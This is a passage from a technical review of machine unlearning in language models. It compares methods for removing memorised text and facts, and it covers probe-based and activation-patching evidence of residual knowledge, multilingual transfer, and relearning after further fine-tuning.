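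A linear model shows why training might store ordinary text in this inconvenient way. Suppose every input has a part that carries general meaning and a part that identifies it. Let $W^*$ be the smallest weight matrix that fits all the other examples, $\Delta$ the correction needed to fit the repeated one, and $n$ the repeated example's identifying part, with length 1. The separate solution is

$$W_{\text{sep}} = W^* + \Delta\, n^\top.$$

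Since $n$ is orthogonal to every other example, deleting the added term would change no other prediction. But this solution adds $\|\Delta\|^2$ to the squared size of the weights. A second solution, which spreads the correction over the $k$ directions already in use plus one new one, adds less. With $k = 9$ and $\|\Delta\| = 2$, the first solution adds 4. Under Ghosal and colleagues' assumptions, the second adds at most 0.6, mainly because ten increases of 0.2 have a much smaller sum of squares than one increase of 2.

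Gradient training in this model ends at the smallest matrix that fits the data, so it never reaches the separate solution. The proof assumes that some spread-out solution fits every example exactly. This assumption may be less realistic for random strings, since they have little in common with the rest of the data. That could explain why they were easier to remove.

Ghosal and colleagues first tried to force memorisation into separate neurons by letting repeated text update only those neurons and all other text update only the rest. The model generalised worse because the general neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories. Deleting the memory neurons afterwards did further damage because the general neurons had adapted to their presence.

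In the main experiment on memorization sinks, 70% of the neurons in certain layers were active for every text, and the other 30% formed a pool. Each text had an identifier that activated the same subset of the pool every time the text appeared. Between repetitions of a text, training on other texts partly overwrites what the shared neurons have stored about it. The neurons in its subset receive fewer conflicting updates, so the memory of the text builds up there. After training, the developer deletes the whole pool.

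Deleting the pool raised the loss on repeated stories from almost zero to about 66% of its level in a model that had not memorised them. The loss on new stories was then close to its level under ordinary training. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on mostly web text, the method closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. The method still worked with errors in up to 10% of the identifiers, but worked much less well when half were inconsistent.

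When Sakarvadia and colleagues tested an earlier version of this idea, their small language model stopped reciting the planted text but could no longer predict ordinary text. Ghosal and colleagues also found that the method harmed smaller models more. Even in their larger models, much of the memory stayed in the shared neurons. They measured only the loss on the stories and didn't ask questions about the plots, so it is unclear whether knowledge of the stories survived.

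### The same data and method, different models

Memorization sinks combine a new way of training with a new way of removing text. To isolate the role of the model, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, 2026) kept the data and the unlearning methods fixed. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia, then made each one unlearn biology.

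In every layer, the researchers reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units for biology. During part of the training, articles about biology updated only these reserved weights, and the model processed a tenth of the other articles without them. The researchers varied the length of this part from 0% to 100% of the training steps, in increments of 20 percentage points. The model's activations for biology and other subjects were further apart when this part was longer.

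Wybitul and colleagues compared the models when each one's loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With a weighted form of gradient difference and with RMU, the loss on unrelated articles rose about a quarter as much in the most separated models as in the ordinarily trained one. With a third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values while training on retained text, that loss rose about three quarters as much, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

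The design rules out differences in data and method, but the training changed more than the overlap between activations, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. It also concentrated biology in a few weights, which could itself reduce the damage unlearning does to other knowledge. (LACUNA, a 2026 testbed, uses designated weights to test whether unlearning methods change the right ones.) The study also had only one model at each level of separation. And because it measured loss on whole articles, a model that could no longer recite them might have scored the same as one that no longer knew any biology. The result concerns damage to retained knowledge and doesn't show whether exact or reworded recall can be removed without the other.

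### When only the wording should go

The aim in copyright cases is to stop a model from reciting a novel while leaving it able to answer questions about the plot, so a fall in reworded recall is undesirable. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this purpose, called CleanSlate, from 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. They gave the model 100 characters of a work and counted the next 100 as extractable if the model's probability of producing them was at least 0.001. They also asked 12,088 questions about the works' contents, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep.

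Choosing which text to unlearn is difficult because the words of songs and books appear in many documents besides the original copies. In one training corpus, exact five-word matches covered 94% of the lyrics of *Never Gonna Give You Up*, in at least 147 documents. A song can also overlap with older text, such as a poem it quotes. Jha and colleagues therefore compared two ways of building the forget set for a request to suppress 50 works. They either searched a training corpus for documents with similar words or used every passage of the requested works that the test would later include.

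The table shows averages over three models with seven or eight billion parameters. UNDIAL trains the model towards an adjusted version of its own predictions. The last two columns give changes in percentage points.

| Forget set | Method | Fall in extractable passages, requested works | Fall in extractable passages, other works | Questions about contents | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
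| Requested works | SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% | −9.6 | −5.1 |
| Requested works | UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | −2.6 | +0.1 |
| Requested works | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −1.2 | −5.9 |
| Word search | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Word search | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.6 | −1.3 |
| Word search | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −2.3 | −12.7 |

UNDIAL removed all extractable passages from the works targeted for suppression, with almost no loss of general ability and only a small loss of knowledge about songs and books. But it also removed 84% of the extractable passages from other works. Every configuration that worked well on the targeted works had this side effect.

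Shared lines explain some of the damage, and the fragility of long exact matches probably explains more. If a 100-character passage is 25 tokens long and has a probability of 0.01, cutting each token's probability by a tenth would stop the passage from counting as extractable, even though the model had hardly changed.

Individual models also differed in whether they lost more factual knowledge or more general ability. After SimNPO training on the requested works, Qwen3-8B lost 21.9 points on questions about the works' contents and 3.9 on general tasks, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 5.7 and 10.4. General damage could explain Llama's drop on the content questions, but Qwen's drop is much too large to explain that way.

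The content questions don't show directly whether the model retains the content of the suppressed works. They cover almost 4,700 works, but a request included only 50 of them, and the reported changes appear to cover the whole set. Separate scores for the 50 works would show whether a model can lose a text's wording but keep its facts. DUSK does score the forgotten document's facts separately. Most unlearned models tested on it reproduced the document less well than the reference did but scored higher on the facts unique to it.

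### What separation depends on

How cleanly a developer can remove something depends most clearly on the model's training, because Ghosal and colleagues and Wybitul and colleagues both varied the training while keeping the text the same. In CleanSlate, the unlearning method also greatly affected how much factual knowledge and general ability the models lost, but no method stopped the models from reciting only the requested works.

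Content matters too. Random strings were easier to remove cleanly than stories, and the curvature edit affected long passages most, quotations less, and facts least. This evidence is harder to interpret because these kinds of content also differ in length and probably in how often they appeared in training, and both affect the results.

Whether these methods remove something may depend more on how widely it appears in the training data than on whether it is wording or a fact. The curvature edit removed rare facts much more than common ones. Memorization sinks should work similarly, because they collect whatever is specific to one text. If Oskeli's birthplace appeared in only one repeated biography, the sink neurons could store "Valparaíso" along with the sentences around it, and deleting those neurons would remove both exact and reworded recall. If many documents mentioned the birthplace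 in different words, the shared neurons would probably learn it, and deleting the sink neurons could remove the biography's wording but leave the fact.

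## Measurements inside the model and recovery after further training

A model can fail on every wording a tester tries and still contain the fact. Suppose a developer subtracts 20 from the score that the model's last layer gives to "Valparaíso" on every prompt. If the model used to name Valparaíso as Maren Oskeli's birthplace with a probability of 0.95, that probability falls to about 0.00000004. The model now fails on the training question, the paraphrase and the misspelt question, although every layer before the last computes the same thing as before. Adding the 20 back restores all the answers.

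Researchers have examined the model's activations, checked which weights the unlearning method changed, or trained the model further to see how quickly the fact returns, because testing more paraphrases would only reveal more failures.

### Information that doesn't reach the output

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, express this possibility as two bounds. Let $S$ be the fact, $C$ the prompt and any answer tokens so far, $R$ the activations just before the last layer, and $Z$ the token that the model outputs. Along some direction in the space of activations, the average position $\mu_S$ depends on the fact, and random variation around it has variance $\tau^2$. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how much a step along this direction changes the tokens' scores relative to one another. Then

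$$I(S;R) \ge \frac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}(\mu_S).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and $N$ is entropy power, which equals the variance for a normal distribution. The first bound gives a minimum for the information the activations carry about the fact, and this minimum grows as the differences between facts grow relative to the noise. The second bound means that the output carries very little information about the fact if the last layer hardly responds to the direction in which the facts differ. With a normally distributed $\mu_S$ of variance 9, a noise variance of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the activations carry at least 1.15 units of information and the output at most 0.0009.

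The two bounds measure different quantities. The first includes everything the activations reveal about the answer, including what the question already implies, while the second includes only what the output adds once the context is known. In an ordinary language model, the context fully determines the activations, so the second quantity is zero even if the model names Valparaíso every time. The proof avoids this problem by treating part of the activations as noise independent of the context. The subtraction example supports the main conclusion without these assumptions, but neither argument shows that unlearning works this way in practice.

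To test that, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output layer, or probe, on the activations of each layer of several unlearned models. They trained each probe to produce the answers to 80% of the forget questions and tested it on the remaining 20%. On TOFU, the probes recovered more than the models' own output did for almost every unlearning method. One MUSE News question was what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The NPO model answered 2004 and the SimNPO model answered 2000, but for both models the probe three layers before the end gave the correct answer, 2005.

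The type of probe also affects which unlearning method looks best. On WMDP's biology questions, RMU reduced multiple-choice accuracy to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and earlier tests with linear probes also found little remaining knowledge. However, probes that generated written answers recovered more knowledge from the RMU model than from the NPO and SimNPO models.

How much of this the unlearned models had retained is less clear, because the probes had learned from other answers in the forget set, which in TOFU could include answers about the same authors. Reisizadeh and colleagues compared each probe with the model's own output, but a probe trained on the retrained reference model would be a better comparison. If that probe also beat the reference model's own output, some of the difference found in the unlearned models would come from training the probe.

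### What a successful probe does not prove

A linear classifier is a simpler probe that labels activations instead of writing text. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained one to recognise text that a model has memorised. For each memorised text, such as the opening of the MIT software licence, they prepared a paraphrase that matched its style but that the model could not recite. They trained the classifier on every text but one and tested it on the one left out, so that it couldn't succeed just by recognising particular words.

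Any two versions of a text differ, whether or not the model has memorised one of them. As a control, Rupa and Andy therefore measured how accurately a classifier could distinguish two paraphrases that the model had not memorised, and subtracted that accuracy. Averaged across layers, the remaining gap was 0.35 for Pythia-70M, 0.19 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.30 for Mistral-7B. But on a fixed set of seven texts, the gap was 0.32 for the trained Pythia-70M and still 0.19 for a version with random weights, which can't have memorised anything. The gap peaked in different layers in these two models, so training did change something, but the control evidently doesn't remove every irrelevant difference between the texts.

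Rupa and Andy then applied five unlearning methods to a small model that had learned to recite one planted sentence. The probe's accuracy stayed at 1.000 after all five. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as they note, a probe that only has to separate one memorised text from one control always succeeds by distinguishing their words. They found the same pattern with four of the methods on Pythia-70M, but there they used the best accuracy from five layers, which reaches 0.929 in one out of twenty trials even with shuffled labels.

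They also tested whether the model needed the information the probe read. When they removed the probe's direction from the activations at one layer of Pythia-70M, the gap at that layer fell from 0.64 to 0.16. The log-probability of the memorised text fell by at most 0.12 per token, and the model still recited it.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information or can still produce the text. The probe may also have detected something other than the fact in question. For example, activations can show that a question about Oskeli came from the training data without containing the answer, "Valparaíso". And if a probe has many adjustable weights and is trained on the forget set, the probe itself may hold some of the knowledge.

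A failed probe doesn't prove removal either. On a task with two equally common labels, an accuracy of 0.1 is as informative as 0.9, because reversing every prediction turns 0.1 into 0.9. Rupa and Andy found that training a model to defeat a probe could reverse the probe's predictions. The probe's accuracy fell below chance, which an auditor might mistake for successful removal, but the activations still separated memorised text from other text.

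### Moving activations between models

In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one model into another while both process the same text, and measure how the second model's prediction changes. This doesn't require a trained probe. Lee and colleagues based their depth score, the best of the 20 metrics they compared, on this technique. They copy activations from the unlearned model into the model as it was before unlearning, because the earlier model can recall the fact and can use activations that contain it.

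For the Oskeli example, all the models would receive the question and the opening of the training answer, "Maren Oskeli was born in". At layer $l$, the researchers replace the original model's activations at the position where it predicts the city. They first use activations from the retrained reference and record how far the log-probability of "Valparaíso" falls, $\Delta_l^{\text{ref}}$. They then repeat this with activations from the unlearned model to get $\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}$. If unlearning has removed the fact, the two falls should be about equal, and if the fact is intact, the second should be close to zero. The depth score averages the ratio of the two, giving more weight to layers where the reference makes more difference:

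$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ref}} \cdot \text{clip}\left(\Delta_l^{\text{unl}} / \Delta_l^{\text{ref}},\, 0,\, 1\right)}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ref}}}.$$

The clip function limits each ratio to between 0 and 1, and the sums include only layers where $\Delta_l^{\text{ref}}$ exceeds 0.05. As a check, Lee and colleagues scored one-billion-parameter models trained without 10%, 50% and 100% of the forget set. The models' depth scores were 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00, respectively.

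In one example, a model had learned through DPO to refuse a question whose answer was "historical fiction". At layer 13, activations from the reference lowered the log-probability of the answer by 1.30 and those from the unlearned model lowered it by 0.30, a ratio of 0.23. The overall depth score was 0.21. The logit lens, which applies the model's last layer directly to activations from earlier layers, gave a score of 0.80 for the same example. Unlearning had changed the activations so that the last layer could not decode the answer from them directly, but the original model's remaining layers still could.

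The comparison included 150 unlearned models, produced by eight methods with different settings. Lee and colleagues chose the best setting for each method using output-based measures of forgetting, privacy and utility, and the table shows the depth score for that setting.

| Method | What it trains the model to do | Depth score |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | Match its own predictions with the training token suppressed | 0.87 |
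| AltPO | Prefer a plausible alternative answer | 0.82 |
| SimNPO | Give the training answer a low probability | 0.74 |
| Refusal with DPO | Prefer "I don't know" to the training answer | 0.69 |
| RMU | Move its activations towards a random vector | 0.67 |
| NPO | Make the training answer less likely than before | 0.62 |
| Gradient difference | Lower the training answer's probability without limit | 0.52 |
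| Refusal with ordinary training | Answer "I don't know" | 0.25 |

A score of 0.77 best separates models that had trained on the facts from models that hadn't, and only UNDIAL and AltPO exceed it. UNDIAL's model was still easy to distinguish from the reference on privacy tests, so its high score doesn't make it the best method. The ranking also depends on the settings. When Lee and colleagues included the depth score in their selection criteria, they chose a higher learning rate for NPO, which raised its score by 0.20.

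For one model trained with ordinary refusals, the average score was 0.62 on yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 on all other types, such as names and book titles. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" acts as a negation of a yes-or-no answer and so changes deeper layers. The position of the answer may be a simpler explanation. "Yes" is the first word of its answer, where the model has learned to begin a refusal. For a name, the test first supplies words such as "The author's full name is", so the model is already past the point where it would refuse.

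The depth score also has limits as a measure of removal. Because the score is clipped, badly damaged activations can score as high as those of a model that never learned the fact. The test uses only the training question and the opening of the training answer, so a high score shows only that the fact is hard to recover from the activations for that wording. Researchers would have to repeat the test on paraphrases to see whether this holds for other wordings.

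### Forming an answer and reading it out

Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, copied activations in the opposite direction, from a Llama-3.1-8B model that knew the TOFU facts into a reference model that had never seen them. By itself, the reference model predicted 61% of the tokens in the forget answers correctly, because many of those tokens are ordinary template words. With activations from the model that knew the facts, it predicted all of the tokens correctly.

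Kim and colleagues conclude that a model first forms an answer in its activations and then reads it out through the remaining layers. The reference model can read out "Valparaíso" without knowing anything about Oskeli, so on this view unlearning should disrupt only the formation of the answer. The 100% figure doesn't show where formation ends, because copying activations from the last layer would nearly always succeed. The more informative finding is that copying began to work consistently at very different layers for different inputs.

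TULIP, their unlearning method, uses the logit lens to estimate this layer for each forget answer, then trains the model so that the activations there no longer point towards the answer token. LUNAR instead redirects activations at one fixed layer towards those that produce refusals. The table shows how well several methods forgot 5% of the TOFU authors. It reports p-values from a test comparing the unlearned model's truth ratios with the reference's, so a value near 1 means the test found little difference.

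| Method | Training questions | Paraphrased questions | Weights rounded to four bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SimNPO | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| RMU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| NPO | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| LUNAR | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| TULIP | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.30 |

Methods that come closer to the reference on the training questions generally do so on paraphrases too. Across the six methods, the two columns have a Pearson correlation of 0.96, or 0.89 without TULIP. The p-values don't measure how much a model recalls, though, and they varied considerably between runs. For LUNAR, the standard deviation over three runs was 0.41 on the training questions.

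TULIP may do well on paraphrases because it removes the fact before the fact is put into a particular sentence, or because of broad suppression. Rounding the weights to four bits lowered TULIP's score from 0.89 to 0.30 while hardly affecting utility. Kim and colleagues suggest that the method's change may be too narrow to survive rounding. TULIP also relies on the logit lens, which failed to detect a recoverable answer in Lee and colleagues' example. Copying activations from a TULIP model into the original model would show whether TULIP has removed the answer or only hidden it from the logit lens.

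### Translation as a strong form of rewording

Translating a question changes almost every token but keeps the fact. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on one language at a time, then trained it with DPO to refuse questions about two authors, either in the same language or in another. An automatic classifier judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

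The model fine-tuned in English scored 93 out of 100 in English before unlearning, but only 10 to 15 in the other four languages. Unlearning in English lowered the English score by 90 points and the others by 4 to 9. The small drops don't show that forgetting failed to transfer, because the model could hardly answer in those languages beforehand.

Testing each model in the language in which it learned the facts avoids this problem. The next table shows how that score changed after unlearning in each of the five languages.

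| Language of the facts | Score before | Unlearned in English | German | Turkish | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −17 | −16 | −13 | −7 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −86 | −8 | −10 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −29 | −95 | −16 | −17 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −11 | −3 | −90 | −6 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | +2 | +6 | +2 | −77 |

Forgetting carried over to a translation much less than it usually does to a paraphrase. There were exceptions, such as the model that learned the facts in Turkish and unlearned them in English. Before unlearning, it rarely recalled the facts in English, scoring only 11 on those questions, yet training it to refuse them lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. The update must have changed weights that the model also uses to answer in Turkish. One possibility is that the model learned to refuse when it saw an author's name in a question, since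 English and Turkish usually spell these names alike. Xiang and colleagues found that transfer was generally strongest between languages with the same script and family, but a shared script isn't enough, since Turkish unlearning had little effect on German.

They also compared activations before and after unlearning. The early and middle layers represent the same question similarly in different languages, and unlearning left this similarity largely intact. Most of the change was in the later layers, which turn the representation into words of a particular language. Adding a single fixed vector to the activations recovered about 50% of the forgotten knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma-2-9B.

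One vector can't contain the answers to dozens of different questions, so the unlearned models must have kept much of that information. This is stronger evidence of suppression than a successful probe, because the models themselves produced the answers. However, the researchers found the vector by comparing the models before and after unlearning. The main experiments also used a small forget set and refusal training, which teaches the model a new reply but does little to make it lose the old fact.

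### When researchers know where the facts are

An unlearning method might change the wrong weights, but this is hard to check in an ordinary model because nobody knows which weights hold a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this by deciding in advance which weights would store certain facts. They continued training two OLMo models, with one and seven billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a different, randomly chosen 5% of the weights in most of the model. Text about a person could update only that group's weights, while ordinary text could update all of them.

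Three of the groups supplied the people to forget, and the other three supplied the people to retain. Boglioni and colleagues then measured how precisely each unlearning method targeted the forget groups' weights. Their localisation AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from those groups changed more than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. They calculated it using several measures of change, some of which also depended on the direction of the change, and reported the best result for each method.

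They tested SimNPO and two methods that try to locate knowledge before changing it, AlphaEdit and MemFlex. For comparison, they built an oracle that applies gradient difference only to the correct weights. The table gives the localisation AUC for email addresses in the smaller model and the exact memorization score for all four kinds of fact, on the training questions and paraphrases of them.

| Method | Localisation AUC | Email address, exact / paraphrased | Phone number | Birth city | Driver's licence |
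|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 / 63.6 | 39.4 / 39.2 | 56.6 / 55.4 | 64.9 / 64.1 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 / 36.7 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 / 18.0 | 1.7 / 1.5 | 6.8 / 5.8 | 0.9 / 0.5 |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6 / 1.6 | 6.3 / 6.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.1 |

SimNPO barely favoured the right weights over the wrong ones, and the other two methods did no better than chance. Yet exact and reworded recall fell together for every method, and their scores never differed by more than about two points across both models, all four kinds of fact and all three metrics. Unlearning can therefore lower recall of a fact in several wordings even when it changes mostly the wrong weights.

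The close agreement probably also reflects the training data, which contained several wordings of the question for each kind of detail, and the evaluation, which supplies part of the answer when it scores later tokens. The metrics also need careful interpretation. For birth cities in the smaller model, the oracle scored 66.6 on extraction strength but 0 on exact memorization. The 66.6 appears to be a floor in the metric rather than a sign of surviving knowledge, because a city's name is only a few tokens long.

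In the larger model, SimNPO's imprecision lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 25 to 31 points, compared with at most 1.5 for the oracle. This damage may explain some of SimNPO's success at forgetting in that model, although the model could still recall the people it was meant to retain.

Boglioni and colleagues next fine-tuned the unlearned models on details of other people, in the same question format. They counted how many of the 100 people in each forget set had a detail leaked at least once in 200 attempts. The AlphaEdit and MemFlex models leaked many email addresses, the SimNPO models fewer, and the oracle models the fewest. The researchers take this as evidence that changing the right weights makes the removal last longer.

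The results for phone numbers and driver's licences complicate that conclusion. For both, SimNPO resisted further training as well as the oracle did, despite its low localisation AUC. In the larger model, MemFlex leaked no phone numbers. These numbers are in one way a cleaner test than email addresses, because a model might guess an email address from a person's name in 200 attempts but is very unlikely to guess a licence number.

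Changing the right weights may therefore help, but the results don't show that it is necessary. SimNPO and MemFlex leaked very different numbers of email addresses, although they barely differ in localisation. The oracle also uses a different objective from SimNPO. Comparing the oracle with gradient difference applied to all the weights would isolate the effect of location.

Precise targeting has two limitations in this experiment. The oracle targets the combined weights of three whole groups, not those of an individual person. Real training also doesn't confine a fact to randomly scattered weights, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memory in ordinary models may not be very localised.

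### What further training brings back

In Lee and colleagues' relearning test, where ROUGE scores rebounded, the depth score changed about as much in the unlearned models as in the retrained reference. The test of each metric covered only the models that metric counted as unlearned, so the result doesn't prove that answers can't return in a model with a high depth score. It does show that the score is less easily distorted by a brief change in output.

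Reisizadeh and colleagues tested recovery on MUSE News by briefly fine-tuning each model on a small part of the forget set. Their own method, PARS, trains a model to forget while also making the facts harder for probes to recover. Two other methods, SURE and SAM, are meant to make unlearning harder to reverse.

| Method | Verbatim score, before → after | Knowledge score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
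| Gradient difference | 22.5 → 73.2 | 53.4 → 57.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 → 78.9 | 47.1 → 52.7 |
| NPO | 0.3 → 41.5 | 41.3 → 50.1 |
| SURE | 0.0 → 39.5 | 38.7 → 49.5 |
| SAM | 0.0 → 41.3 | 42.3 → 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 → 26.8 | 40.1 → 45.3 |

Verbatim recall rose by 26 to 65 points, while knowledge rose by only 4 to 11. Verbatim recall also had more room to rise, since several models started near zero. But the gradient difference and SimNPO models ended well above the original model's verbatim score of 56.3, so at least part of their increase must be new learning. New learning can't be separated from recovery without applying the same fine-tuning to a retrained reference model.

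PARS had the lowest scores after fine-tuning, which fits the idea that removing information from activations makes it harder to bring back. Reisizadeh and colleagues report that PARS lowered verbatim recall after fine-tuning by 61% compared with SAM, but the scores, 26.8 for PARS and 41.3 for SAM, amount to a reduction of only 35%.

Later instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and answer questions, can instead restore knowledge of the unlearned text more than exact recall of it. In *A Mean Teacher Algorithm for Unlearning of Language Models* (2025), instruction tuning after unlearning raised the MUSE knowledge score from 40.2 to 58.1, but the verbatim score only from 12.3 to 14.3. The unlearned model may have kept many of the facts but lost some of its ability to answer questions, which instruction tuning then repaired. If the instruction data didn't mention the unlearned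 articles, the tuning couldn't have taught the model the facts in them.

The knowledge score measures word overlap, though, so a model that learns to give short, direct answers could score higher without recalling any more facts. Giving the retrained reference the same instruction tuning would help separate these effects. If the reference also gained about 18 points, better question answering could explain the whole increase. If it gained much less, the unlearned model had probably retained facts that it could not express before the tuning.

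In both experiments, the score that rose most was for the task most similar to the further training. Training on part of MUSE's forget set, which consists of running text, mainly restored recitation, while instruction tuning mainly restored question answering. Even training unrelated to the forgotten articles could therefore restore reworded recall, and a developer who tests only whether the model can recite the articles could miss it.
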